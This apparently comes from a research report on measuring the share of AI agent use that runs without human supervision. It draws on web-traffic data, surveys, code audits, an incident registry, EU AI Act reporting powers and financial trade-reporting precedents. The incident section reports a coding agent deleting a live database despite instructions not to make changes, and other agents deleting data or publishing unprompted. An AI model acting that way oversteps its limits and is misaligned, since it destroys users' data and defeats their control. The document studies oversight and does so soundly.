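The 59% is Muse's share of the requests that HUMAN attributed to agents. The denominator excludes people and other bots, so the figure would be the same whether agents made 0.1% or 30% of all visits. A product's share can also fall while its use grows. ChatGPT Agent went from 28.5% to 15.9% of agent requests in a month when its own requests rose by 44%. The share of Comet, Perplexity's browser, fell from 40.7% in August to 3.6% in October, but its own requests fell by only about 30%, because there were eight times as many agent requests in total.

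Some of the growth in such figures may come from better detection. DataDome, another security company, detected Muse only in the last nine days of September, although the agent had been available since the 8th. Muse would therefore appear in DataDome's daily counts about two weeks late.

In August, online shops, media and travel sites received more than 98% of the agent traffic that HUMAN observed, and financial services received 0.4%. In October, 85% of agent requests went to product and search pages and 1.9% reached a checkout, so most of this traffic is agents reading pages. The checkout requests, whose number roughly doubled that month, are more relevant to concerns about unsupervised actions. A program that checks invoices overnight may never visit a website, so it wouldn't appear in these data.

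HUMAN sells a product for controlling agents, so it benefits if website owners believe that agent traffic is growing fast. Its August report ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration. The counts may still be right, but the company describes its method too briefly for an outsider to reproduce them.

Nobody knows how many agents go unrecognised. Lagonsin (2026), in *AI agents surge on protected transactions, Arkose says*, gives figures from Arkose Labs, which sells fraud protection. Between July and September, 97.7% of the agent sessions that Arkose judged legitimate carried no verified identity. Muse, for example, looks like an ordinary Chrome browser. An analyst who counted only verified agents would have found about one in 43 of these sessions. The 97.7% covers only sessions that Arkose recognised as agents, so it leaves out any agents that Arkose mistook for people.

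Ordinary web analytics do worse because they can count an agent's visits as human. PPC Land's *AI agent traffic dips in May but blocking rates keep climbing* gives the example of a price-comparison agent that views a product 40 times in an hour, which standard reports show as 40 human visits. Other traffic can also be mistaken for AI traffic. HUMAN Security's *The CISO's Guide to AI and Agentic Traffic* warns that many requests labelled as coming from the bots of ChatGPT, Mistral and Perplexity came from somewhere else.

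Even a perfect count of agents would not show how closely people supervise them. Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026) explains that a component called Sentinel checks each action Muse suggests and allows it, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval. Muse needs approval for more sensitive actions, but it can carry out lower-risk tasks that the user has authorised in advance. When Muse places an order, the shop can't tell whether the user approved that particular order or gave a general permission beforehand.

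### Identifiers for agents

In 2024 Chan and colleagues proposed agent identifiers, which would let a website or other service see whether an AI agent is involved in an interaction, and which one. Watermarks do something similar for AI-generated text and images, but identifiers would also cover actions such as booking a flight. Chan and colleagues wanted the idea and its drawbacks studied further before anyone put it into practice.

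Some companies now use a version of it called Web Bot Auth. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, is still drafting the specification. The IETF's *HTTP Message Signatures for Bots* (2026) is the September draft. The scheme works as follows:

1. The company that operates an agent creates a pair of cryptographic keys. It keeps one secret and publishes the other at a standard web address.
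2. The agent signs its requests with the secret key and adds a line that says where to find the public one.
3. The website, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A program that copies only the agent's name will fail the check because it doesn't have the secret key. OpenAI signs requests from ChatGPT's cloud browser, and its *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting* says that HUMAN and the hosting company Vercel verify them automatically. The first agents in the signed category described in Cloudflare's *The age of agents* were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser.

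Signing is voluntary, so the agents that sign won't be a random sample. Arkose Labs expects agents to identify themselves at checkout, where being recognised gets the payment accepted, but not at login, where being recognised may get them blocked. If so, signed traffic will over-represent purchases.

A signature also identifies the service that sent a request, not the person responsible for it. In Cloudflare's description of the scheme, the "user" who directs an agent can be a human or another program. The standard could add a signed field recording whether and when a person approved the action. This would give websites a record of supervision that they now lack, although its accuracy would depend on the agent's operator.

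### What business surveys ask

Surveys can reach the people who know whether anyone checks an AI system's work, but most so far have asked only whether people or firms use AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares three American surveys for the Federal Reserve. Their estimates of AI adoption for late 2025 range from 18% to 78%.

| Survey | Who answers | Result | What the percentage counts |
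|---|---|---|---|
| Business Trends and Outlook Survey | Businesses | 18% | Firms that use AI |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Individuals | 41% | Workers who use generative AI for work |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | 54% | Workers whose firm uses language models |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Executives | 78% | Workers whose firm uses any AI |

Allen thinks much of the gap comes from counting firms in some surveys and workers in others. Suppose an economy has 99 firms with ten employees each and one firm with 1,000, and only the large firm uses AI. Then 1% of firms use AI, but about half of all workers are at a firm that does. Similarly, in the United States, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of firms but 56% of employment.

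The wording of a survey question also affects reported adoption. Until November 2025, the first survey in the table, run by the Census Bureau, asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". It now asks about use "in any of its business functions". Reported adoption in manufacturing was 7.5 percentage points higher under the new question, an increase of 159%.

These adoption rates don't measure how much people supervise AI. A shop whose owner once asked a chatbot to draft an advertisement counts as an adopter, and so does an insurer that uses AI to pay half its pet claims without human involvement. Adoption could therefore reach 100% of firms with hardly any fully automated use, or stay at 18% while the adopting firms stopped checking AI output.

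*Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (Verì, 2026), a study of eleven teams at one software company, shows how much survey answers depend on the question. The company's interviewer used different forms for different teams. On one form, 32 of 33 people answered "Can the agent execute actions?" by choosing at least one action, such as editing files or running commands. Another form had a question about both execution and human control. Of the ten people who answered it, one chose unsupervised execution, three said the agent needed approval, two said no and four were unsure.

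Either 97% or 10% could be reported for the same company. Verì reports the two results separately because an agent that can run commands may or may not have someone approving them, and the respondent may never have used that feature. The 10% is very uncertain, and would be 50% if all four people who were unsure had unsupervised agents. Even in a random sample, one person in ten would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 2% to 40%, and this sample included only staff who were available and willing to talk. Perhaps the most useful result is that four in ten were unsure, which suggests that a survey should ask whoever runs the process.

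A better survey question would ask for counts from one process over one month instead of a yes or no. It could ask, "In the process where your business uses AI most, how many cases did the AI handle last month? In how many did its output take effect before anyone working for you had seen it?" The survey should allow "don't know" as an answer. A follow-up could ask how often reviewers changed the output, since a reviewer who never changes anything may not be reading it.

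The Census Bureau could ask this on a large scale. Its business survey gets about 20,000 responses per round. If 18% of those firms use AI, about 3,600 could answer, and the random error on a yes-or-no question would be under two percentage points. Getting honest answers would be harder. Allen suggests that executives may feel pressure to say that they use AI. They probably feel the opposite pressure about admitting a lack of supervision, because few managers would want to tell a government agency that nobody checks the output. If so, a survey would underestimate full automation.

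### How far agents go before a person steps in

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, asked a question closer to supervision. They surveyed 306 people who build agents and kept the 86 responses that concerned systems in production or in a pilot. Sixty of these gave the number of steps that the agent takes before a person intervenes. It was fewer than ten for 68% of the systems and fewer than five for 47%. (The abstract describes the first group as taking "at most 10" steps.)

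These numbers are evidence against the idea that most working agents in 2025 ran for hours alone. They don't measure how much AI use is fully automated, because a step can take effect long before a person checks the work. An agent that sends three emails before asking for instructions has sent all three unsupervised, whereas an agent that takes 40 steps to prepare a report, which an engineer then reads, may have done nothing important unsupervised.

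The team's 20 interviews with developers include similar cases. Some agents only suggest actions, and engineers carry them out. In other systems, a second model scores the agent's confidence in each response, and people review the uncertain ones and a random sample of the rest. The remaining responses may take effect without anyone reading them.

With 60 answers, random error alone means the true figure behind the 68% could be between about 56% and 79%. The choice of respondents matters more. Pan and colleagues recruited them through a conference, a meetup, an online course and professional networks, so the respondents probably follow the field closely and may build more ambitious agents than most developers. But a company that runs something risky without supervision has good reason to ignore the invitation. The direction of the bias is therefore unclear, and Pan and colleagues advise against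 treating the results as fixed estimates of prevalence.

The survey is also old for this subject. It closed in October 2025, before most of the rise in agents' share of OpenRouter's tokens. Agents may take many more steps now, and repeating the question would show whether they do.

### Reading an agent's code

An agent's orchestration code, the ordinary software around the model, sets which tools the model may use, how long it can continue and when it must request human input. In *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025) score this code without running it, which costs little and can't cause any damage.

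To try the method, three researchers rated ten applications of AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. They rated each application's autonomy as lower, middle or higher on five attributes. Two of the attributes, actions and environment, determine an application's possible impact, and the other three concern oversight. The table shows the ratings for Dream Team, an application for software development.

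| Attribute | What the researchers look for in the code | Dream Team's autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Whether the agent can run code, or only use fixed tools or talk | Higher: it can run code |
| Environment | Whether that code runs in a container that protects the host computer | Middle: it does |
| Orchestration | Whether the exchanges between agents have a limit | Middle: they do |
| Human in the loop | Whether the setting for human input is "always", "terminate" or "never" | Higher: "never" for the agents that do the work |
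| Observability | Whether users can see what the agents are doing | Lower: they have a display |

The fourth rating, for Dream Team, is higher than the published scoring rules imply. Dream Team has one agent that consults a person, while the agents that carry out the work don't, and the rules put such mixed settings in the middle. Another application, GraphRAG_Ollama, also has one agent that consults a person and others that don't, but it is rated lower than Dream Team. Cihon and colleagues mention that the person can be a fallback or the main source of input, which may explain the difference. If so, the ratings depend on someone's judgement of what the person is for, and a program that searched code for the setting would get different answers.

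The researchers agreed fairly well on this attribute, with a kappa of 0.65, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools that the standard settings don't show.

Seven of the ten applications got the highest autonomy rating on the human-in-the-loop criterion. Cihon and colleagues chose five of the applications for their popularity and five for their significance, and several are platforms where users build and configure their own agents, so the result doesn't mean that 70% of agents run unsupervised.

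Code also can't show what happens when someone runs it. An agent set to "always" ask for input can continue without a person answering if the developer has given it an automatic reply that is sent after a delay. If the setting is "never", a user may still watch every step on the screen or review the result before using it. The code doesn't record how many people run it either, so a forgotten experiment counts as much as a program with a million users.

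Code is better evidence about defaults. Most of the ten applications kept AutoGen's standard settings, although one, Composio, consistently overrode the default that runs code in a protective container. If other developers behave the same way, an analyst could learn the initial settings of many agents by reading the defaults of a few popular frameworks. The analyst could then check each new version to see when a framework stops asking for approval. Cihon and colleagues suggest using AI to extend the method to all open-source applications of AutoGen. Analysts would need a company's permission or a legal right to see the code of its private agents.

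### Why incident reports can't supply the share

Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, collected 487 public reports of failures, attacks and demonstrated weaknesses involving AI agents from 2022 to 2026. They labelled each report by the agent's autonomy and by whether anyone suffered actual harm. Among the 336 reports in which a generative AI system acted, actual harm occurred in 54% of the fully autonomous cases and 8% of the cases where consequential actions needed explicit confirmation.

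It is tempting to conclude that removing approval makes harm almost seven times as likely. The underlying counts don't support that.

| How the event became public | Harm realised, approval-gated | Harm realised, fully autonomous |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in the real world | 1 of 1 | 17 of 17 |
| Failure with no attacker | 1 of 1 | 13 of 16 |
| Disclosure of a weakness | 0 of 13 | 1 of 20 |
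| Research demonstration | 0 of 10 | 1 of 6 |
| All | 2 of 25 (8%) | 32 of 59 (54%) |

Across these two groups, harm occurred in 32 of the 35 real attacks and failures but in only two of the 49 disclosures and demonstrations. The groups differ mainly in their mix of these record types. Real attacks and failures make up 33 of the 59 fully autonomous records but only two of the 25 approval-gated ones. If the approval-gated records had the same mix as the fully autonomous ones, and their harm rate for each type stayed the same, harm would occur in 56% of them, slightly more than in the fully autonomous group. Kumar and colleagues make a similar adjustment across all 487 records and get 41% for approval-gated and 45% for fully autonomous systems.

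This doesn't show that approval is useless either, since two real events are too few to support a conclusion. The registry also misses most cases where approval works, because there is usually nothing to report. If employees stop 99 dangerous payments and miss one, the registry may receive only one approval-gated record, and it will be a case of realised harm. To measure the effect of approval, a researcher would need to compare similar agents with and without it, and include the runs where nothing went wrong.

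The registry can't show how prevalent full automation is, for the same reason. Fully autonomous cases make up 59 of the 336 records, or 18%, but nobody counted the agents that ran without incident. The 18% also depends on who publishes. One security research site supplied 75 of the records, none with realised harm, while a malware campaign with thousands of victims counts as one record.

The labels don't match fully automated use exactly. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to make changes. Kumar and colleagues class the incident as semi-autonomous because a user had delegated the coding task, even though the agent ran several consequential commands without approval for each one. Unless someone was watching and could have stopped it, the deletion was fully automated. The 59 records therefore probably leave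 out some fully automated actions. The labels may contain other errors, because the second reviewer could see the first one's decisions and the researchers' employer sells security products for agents.

Individual records are more useful than the percentages. The full registry contains 92 failures that no attacker triggered, 87 of which caused actual harm. Some describe agents that deleted data or published something without being told to. An analyst can use such cases to check what companies say about their supervision. For example, if a firm says in a survey that staff approve every deletion, but its agent has deleted a customer's files without approval, the survey answer needs correcting.

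## What governments can ask AI companies to report

Most of the records that could show whether anyone supervised an agent belong to the companies that run AI models and the businesses that use them. Governments can ask for those records, and in some cases demand them. No law in the EU yet requires a company to report what share of its AI use is unsupervised, but a statistical office could design a request that would produce that figure.

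### Three routes to the data

Stein and colleagues describe three ways for governments to get data on how people use AI: voluntary provision, mandatory reporting and independent research.

Under a voluntary arrangement, a government might ask for a single statistic, such as an application's number of users, or for regular totals, like the aggregated data that payment companies send to Britain's Office for National Statistics. Such arrangements are flexible, but they depend on companies' goodwill, and the companies that share the most may not be typical. This could bias estimates of automation in either direction. Companies that sell agents may want to advertise how much work their agents do without human help, while those whose agents have caused trouble may prefer to publish nothing.

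Mandatory reporting usually needs legislation. Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, for example, lets the ONS require businesses to answer its surveys. Stein and colleagues expect mandatory reporting to bring broad compliance, but to work well only if officials know enough to ask targeted questions. If a law required companies to report their "automated" share without defining the term, Anthropic might report 45% and Google about 12%, even though the behaviour they were measuring could be much the same.

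Independent researchers mostly have to rely on public sources, such as WildChat, a collection of a million ChatGPT conversations, and SimilarWeb's estimates of website visits. Governments can fund their research and give them access to unpublished data.

Stein and colleagues also list data points that governments could start requesting. These four bear on automation:

| Data point | Possible use in an estimate | Drawback that Stein and colleagues name |
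|---|---|---|
| Total inference volume (how much work the models do for users) | Sets the size of the denominator | The data are coarse, and a survey may be enough |
| Volume by sector | Shows how much weight each industry should get | It may reveal gaps in the market to competitors |
| Degree of tool use in an application | Shows where agents could act alone | The specific tools may be proprietary |
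| Anonymised chat logs, shared with consent | Lets reviewers read what happened | Privacy, and people who know they are sharing are a biased sample |

Degree of tool use comes closest to measuring automation, but Stein and colleagues propose it only as a way to assess AI's potential to operate autonomously. Two clinics could use the same agent to book appointments, with a receptionist approving every booking at one and nobody checking them at the other. Both would report the same degree of tool use, because the agents make the same tool calls. A rise in tool use is a good reason to ask about supervision, but it doesn't show how much supervision there is.

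Logs that users have agreed to share probably under-represent unattended use, because the people who volunteer their conversations mostly use AI by chatting with it. A company that uses AI to process invoices overnight has little reason to share its prompts, which all contain its suppliers' data.

### What the EU's AI Act provides

The EU's AI Act requires companies to keep some relevant records and lets authorities demand others. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. The dates below are the current ones.

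| Rule | Date |
|---|---|
| The Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2026 |
| Guidance on plans for monitoring high-risk systems is due | 2 September 2027 |
| High-risk rules, including logging, start for listed uses such as hiring and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules start for AI in regulated products | 2 August 2028 |
| Public authorities' older high-risk systems must comply | 2 August 2030 |

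**Logs.** A high-risk system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. These logs are used to identify risks and monitor how the system operates, among other purposes, according to *Article 12 Record-Keeping* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Companies that supply high-risk systems must keep the logs they control for at least six months, according to the firm's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*. By default, Google keeps API logs for much less time, 55 days.

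The logs don't have to show whether a person approved a decision, except in remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, where they must identify the people who verified the results. *Record-Keeping*, a draft compliance guide from the company BAUER GROUP, goes further than the law by listing this as a minimum requirement for high-risk systems in general.

The logging duty also covers only a small part of AI use. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists high-risk uses such as scoring exams, sorting CVs and deciding who gets credit, and notes that most AI systems pose limited or no risk. Software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's API sample, isn't on the list. An agent that handles claims for spoiled food probably wouldn't be covered either. If a company puts a system on the market before the rules start, it can usually keep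 selling that system without the new logs until it significantly changes the design.

Suppliers of high-risk systems must have a plan for monitoring them after release. The Omnibus removed the Commission's power to impose a common template for these plans, to give companies more flexibility. The Commission will publish a voluntary template instead, which could include a question about how many decisions took effect before anyone reviewed them. But companies could leave that question out, and their answers might not be comparable.

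Suppliers must also report serious incidents. If the same company made both the system and the general-purpose model behind it, the report normally goes to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission. Like public incident records, these reports can't show what share of AI use is fully automated. Neither duty is likely to produce much data before December 2027, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk don't apply until then.

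The European Commission can already enforce its powers over general-purpose AI models, such as GPT or Claude. *Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets it ask a model's provider for the documentation the Act requires and for any other information it needs to assess compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, and the Commission can fine the provider for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

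The Commission could ask about unsupervised use if it were investigating, for example, whether a company had properly assessed the risks of its most capable model. It would find it harder to justify regular requests for statistics. The company it asks might also not have the data. The Act defines a provider as the firm that develops a model, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name, as Future of Life Institute's *Article 91* explains. Anthropic is therefore the provider of a Claude model on Amazon's Bedrock service, but it can't see Bedrock's logs.

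The AI Office has stronger powers over products such as ChatGPT and Claude Code, whose makers also developed the underlying models. It can demand information, inspect premises and order a company to retain data. A company that ignores a binding request risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily income or turnover. But the AI Office may use what it collects under these powers only for the purposes of the Act, so it couldn't simply pass the data to a statistical office for a labour market study.

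An authority could use these powers to find out how one company supervises one system. To calculate the share of AI use that is fully automated across the whole economy, it would need totals that no company has to compile.

Even where logs exist, they may be hard to combine. A common format would make it much easier to count decisions across companies. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management.

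### American proposals on jobs and tokens

In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act. As introduced, the bill would require large companies and federal agencies to tell the Department of Labor every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI.

Those numbers would help economists, but they wouldn't show whether people supervise the AI. An insurer that fully automates half of its claims while its business doubles may report no layoffs. Another insurer may report ten because its remaining staff work faster with a chatbot, even though they check everything it writes, so none of its AI use is fully automated.

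Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index of how intensively each industry and region uses generative AI. AI companies already count tokens for billing, so they could report totals without a new survey of their customers. The index would convert text, images and other output into a common unit, the "normalized token equivalent". The US standards agency, NIST, could set rules for counting tokens and protecting confidential data.

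The index would be a good source for the denominator, but it would share the problems of tokens as a unit, because it would rise whenever agents reread more files. If companies made the small addition of splitting their totals into sessions with a person typing and sessions started by a script, the index would also show which industries run the most AI without a person typing.

### What cloud companies could report

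Heim and colleagues propose that compute providers, the companies that rent out computing power, keep high-level records of how customers use their hardware and report to governments where the law requires it. Compute providers could then serve as an independent check on AI companies' reports about themselves, which may be unreliable. The proposal mainly concerns the most advanced AI systems and leaves out services that offer ready-made models, apparently including Bedrock. Heim and colleagues think similar duties could apply to those services.

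The United States began to build part of such a scheme with Executive Order 14110, which called for compute providers to identify their foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The reports would have covered training, so they would have shown little about everyday use.

Billing data show how much hardware a customer rented and for how long. Suppose two firms get identical bills for renting the same type of server for a month to run an open-weight model. One uses it for a chat tool whose answers employees read, and the other uses it to approve refunds overnight. Data on how busy the hardware was might show that the second firm's server is used mostly at night, but not whether an employee checks the refunds before they are paid.

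The bill is an imprecise measure even of volume. A server that can produce 10,000 tokens a second would produce about 26 billion in 30 days if it ran constantly, but 2.6 billion if it were busy a tenth of the time. An analyst would need the hardware data, and some idea of the model's size, to tell these cases apart.

Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing might eventually let customers prove more detailed facts about their workloads without revealing sensitive data. A customer could perhaps prove that its software waits for an approval signal before paying, but it still couldn't prove that the person who sent the signal had read anything.

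Compute records are most useful for finding AI use that other sources miss. If hardware data suggest twice as much use as AI companies report, the difference is a rough measure of use that nobody has classified. Some of it will come from open-weight models running on rented servers.

### Measuring supervision without prescribing it

Anthropic argues that it is too early for governments to mandate particular forms of oversight. It thinks requiring a person to approve every action "will create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits", because experienced users tend to watch an agent and step in when needed. It would rather have regulators ask whether people can monitor the agent and intervene.

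The argument has some merit. Most of the professional testers in Anthropic's own experiment approved a clearly dangerous command, so compulsory approval could lead people to click through requests with little scrutiny. But Anthropic sells agents and would bear some of the cost of such a rule. Its evidence on experienced users also comes mostly from programming, where people can test and review the output before releasing it. Anthropic acknowledges that oversight may develop differently in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

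The argument against requiring approval is weakest for irreversible actions. Only 0.8% of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample appeared irreversible, so requiring approval for those alone would cause far less friction than requiring it for every call.

Governments can require companies to report unsupervised AI use without limiting it. A bank that had to report what share of its AI use is unsupervised could report 90% and carry on as before. Anthropic's preferred test, whether people are able to intervene, also requires data. To apply it, a regulator needs to know how many agents each person watches and how quickly the agents act.

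Reporting can still change behaviour. A company that dislikes its automation figure might add an approval button that employees press without reading what they are approving. Stein and colleagues raise a similar problem with misuse statistics, which may give companies a reason to detect less misuse. Governments that request data on supervision should therefore also ask how long approvals take and how often people refuse them, and someone other than the company should check a sample of the answers.

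### A draft request

A statistical office could send the following request to AI companies and cloud services that run models for others.

| Element | Draft terms |
|---|---|
| Population | All requests from customers in the country during one quarter, including API traffic, agent sessions started by scripts, and the company's own use |
| Unit | Sessions for the company's own products and requests for the API, with tokens for both. Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders are counted separately |
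| Oversight categories | A person approved the output before it took effect; a person was watching and could have stopped it in time; neither; unknown |
| Sampling rule | A random sample drawn every week, covering 1,000 API customers a quarter with ten requests each |
| Validation sample | An independent auditor checks one in ten of those customers |
| Interval | Quarterly |

A government's reporting request needs a size threshold to spare small companies. The threshold would work better in tokens than in users, the measure the EU's Digital Services Act uses when it sets its threshold for very large platforms at 45 million. A service with 200 business customers could process more documents unattended than a chatbot with millions of users, and a token threshold would include it. The request would still miss models that companies run on their own hardware, so the government would need a separate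 business survey for those.

The "Neither" category corresponds to fully automated use. Its definition on the customer form should include actions that only another AI checked or that a person reviewed only afterwards.

An AI company often can't tell whether a customer's staff review the output, so the question has to go to the customer. The company would select customers with probability proportional to their number of requests, then send each a short questionnaire that identifies ten requests by time and reference number. The customer would look these up in its own records and choose a category for each. This would work even if the AI company never stores the customer's text. The company would sample weekly because some logs expire within a month or two.

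Asking many customers about a few requests each is better than asking a few customers about many. Requests from one customer tend to be alike, since a firm that doesn't check one invoice probably doesn't check the next. Statisticians measure the resulting loss of precision with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*,

where *m* is the number of requests per customer and *ρ* runs from 0, if a customer's requests are no more alike than anyone else's, to 1, if they are all the same. Suppose that *ρ* is 0.5. With 1,000 customers and ten requests each, the design effect is 5.5, so the 10,000 answers are worth about 1,800 independent ones. The margin of error for a share near 50% is then about 2.3 percentage points. With 400 customers and 25 requests each, the total is still 10,000, but the margin grows to 3.5 points.

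Customers' refusals to answer could distort the estimate more than sampling error. If customers answer for only 60% of the sampled requests and report that 30% of those were fully automated, the true share could be anywhere from 18% to 58%. This is the best argument for a legal duty to reply, such as the one the UK's Office for National Statistics can impose.

The auditor would check customers' answers against their approval logs and, where possible, read the code that runs the agent, as Cihon and colleagues did. If the code never waits for human input, a claim that staff approve every action is probably false, unless they do so in another system. The statistical office should pay the auditor, because industry-funded monitoring can be of low quality, as Stein and colleagues warn.

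The audited answers would also give AI companies the independently confirmed records they need to correct their own classifiers' totals.

Companies should report these figures every quarter. Agents' share of tokens on OpenRouter rose by about 16 percentage points a quarter over the past year, so an annual figure would be badly out of date by the time anyone used it. Companies should also report any change to their default settings or classifiers. When a classifier changes, they should relabel part of the previous quarter's sample with the new one.

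The first round could be much simpler than the full survey. Stein and colleagues recommend starting with a few data points and refining the questions after seeing the answers. A company that makes a coding agent could begin by counting the sessions started by scripts, the sessions with permission checks switched off, and the tokens used by each group. These counts could help governments decide what to examine first in the full survey.

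## What monitoring of finance and telecommunications can teach

European market regulators receive a record of nearly every trade in shares and many other instruments, including whether a person or an algorithm made the decision. This is the closest precedent for asking companies who approved an AI system's actions. Reporting systems for payments, money laundering and phone calls are less similar, but their successes and failures are relevant to the same design choices.

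### The algorithm field in a trade report

An investment firm in the EU must report each trade to its national regulator before midnight on the next working day, according to guidelines from ESMA, the EU's markets authority. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/590* (2016), which has applied since January 2018, lists 65 fields for the report. Field 57 identifies the person or algorithm in the firm responsible for deciding what to buy or sell. Field 59 identifies the person or algorithm responsible for executing the trade, which includes choices such as which exchange gets the order.

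The firm enters a national identifier, such as a passport number, for a person and its own code for an algorithm. Each code is unique to one program or trading strategy and stays the same over time. The Commission wanted these fields to help catch market abuse, since the person or algorithm that made a decision may be responsible for the abuse. The fields can also be used to calculate an automated share. The table shows a simplified version of 1,000 reports from an invented firm.

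| What happened | Investment decision (57) | Execution (59) | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A program buys shares for the firm itself and places the order | ALGO-31 | ALGO-08 | 400 |
| A trader decides to buy, and a program places the order | Trader's ID | ALGO-08 | 250 |
| A trader decides to buy and places the order | Trader's ID | Trader's ID | 100 |
| A program picks shares for a client's managed portfolio, and a trader places the order | ALGO-44 | Trader's ID | 50 |
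| A client orders shares, and a program places the order | Blank | ALGO-08 | 150 |
| A client orders shares and specifies how to trade them | Blank | NORE | 50 |

Firms leave field 57 blank when the client made the investment decision. ESMA guidance reproduced by Better Regulation, a compliance information service, requires firms always to fill in field 59, entering "NORE" if a client or someone else outside the firm decided how to execute the trade.

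An algorithm appears in both fields in 400 reports, which is 40% of the total and half of the 800 reports in which the firm made the investment decision. In the other 200, the order could have come from a person or from a fund's own program, so the share of trades with no human decision on this side is between 40% and 60%. The regulator could narrow the range by looking up the reports of any clients that are investment firms themselves. An analyst who looked only at execution would put the share at 80%, because programs place many orders that people have decided on.

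### What the label misses

A person and a program often both take part in executing a trade. The firm then names whichever is "primarily responsible", using criteria that it sets in advance. Suppose that at each of two firms, programs alone execute 40% of trades, traders alone execute 20%, and the two work together on the rest. If one firm attributes the shared trades to the program and the other attributes them to the trader, the first will report that 80% of its trades are automated and the second will report 40%, even though they trade in the same way. A separate code for shared trades would prevent this discrepancy.

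The label also doesn't show whether a trader was supervising the algorithm, and neither does the rest of the EU report. The report gives the country of the branch that supervises the trader when a person made the decision. That field doesn't apply when an algorithm made it, and ESMA tells regulators to reject any report where it is filled in.

EU rules separately require firms to monitor their algorithmic trading in real time, so someone should be watching even when an algorithm appears in both fields. But that person may not be able to stop a particular trade. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019), a study by two economists at the CFTC, the American derivatives regulator, measured how long large traders kept their positions. For many contracts, the median for automated trading was much less than a day, and often under a minute. At that speed, a supervisor could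 switch off a faulty program before it made more trades but could hardly have vetoed the one it had just made.

The invented firm's 40% figure greatly overstates full automation if general monitoring counts as supervision, but it may be about right if supervision requires a chance to stop the individual trade. We can't tell from the reports which reading is better, because they don't include how much time a person had to react.

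### What labelled trades have revealed

Haynes and Roberts used records from CME, the Chicago exchange group, that show whether each order came from an automated system. The table gives their results for two two-year periods, each from November to October. The remaining volume was traded off the electronic platform, in trading pits or privately negotiated deals.

| Product group | Automated, 2014–16 | Automated, 2016–18 | Manual, 2016–18 | Possible range for trades automated on both sides, 2016–18 |
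|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign exchange | 82.7% | 84.4% | 14.4% | 70–84% |
| Equities | 71.6% | 73.7% | 25.1% | 49–74% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% | 25.3% | 46–71% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% | 29.4% | 38–68% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% | 26.7% | 40–67% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% | 41.3% | 14–56% |

The last column is calculated from the other figures. Every trade has a buyer and a seller, and the published percentages appear to count each side separately. If so, the share of trades automated on both sides lies between the automated share minus the manual share (if every manual order met an automated one) and the whole automated share (if manual orders met only each other). So more than half of the volume in agricultural contracts was automated, but as little as 14% may have involved no manual order.

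Haynes and Roberts had data that labeled both orders in each trade, so they didn't have to work with such ranges. They found that trades automated on both sides had increased in every individual product they tracked except Nasdaq 100 futures. AI agents are beginning to deal with each other in a similar way, for example when a shopping agent writes to a company's customer-service agent. A provider that sees only one side of that exchange can't tell whether a person is on the other.

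The Nasdaq contract was the exception, with automated trading falling even as total volume rose from 134 million to 176 million contracts. Someone extrapolating from the other products would have wrongly predicted a rise.

The labels also show that speed is a poor substitute for them. Automated orders dominate the fastest trades, but those trades also include some manual orders, because a fast program may respond to an order that a person has just placed. An analyst who inferred automation from timing alone would misclassify those manual orders, much as a router may misclassify an API key that many employees share.

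Some changes in the automated share have little to do with decisions to automate. When futures contracts are about to expire, traders move their positions to later ones, and manual trading temporarily rises. A sample from one such week would understate automation, which is a reason to distrust one-week samples of AI use as well. The automated share also depends on the mix of trades. In the main S&P 500 contract, 77% of ordinary volume was automated, but only 32% of volume in spread trades, which combine several contracts. If spread trades grew from 10% to 30% of volume and both rates stayed the same, the overall automated share would fall from 72.5% to 63.5%.

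Finally, a label covers only the trades that pass through the system that applies it. Nearly all trading in coal and electricity futures took place off the electronic platform, so the data show almost no automation there. In biofuels, the share of volume traded off the platform rose from 85.3% to 90.8%, and the automated share halved to 1.2%. AI models that companies run on their own hardware would leave a similar gap in data on AI use.

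### Cost, errors and a useful simplification

Britain kept the EU's transaction reporting rules when it left the single market, and the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has since examined which parts are worth the money. The FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2025) estimates that firms spend £493 million a year on these reports. The FCA uses them to detect market abuse, supervise firms and respond to crises. It also shares them with the Bank of England, which monitors how easily investors can trade in core markets.

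Firms spent some of this money reporting data of limited use. In 2024 they sent 14 billion data points in five fields that the FCA had already stopped enforcing for that reason. The final rules, summarised in the FCA's *Improving the UK transaction reporting regime* (2026), cut the number of fields from 65 to 52 from April 2028, and the FCA expects them to save firms more than £100 million a year. A government that starts with a long questionnaire about AI use could also make firms report data of little use.

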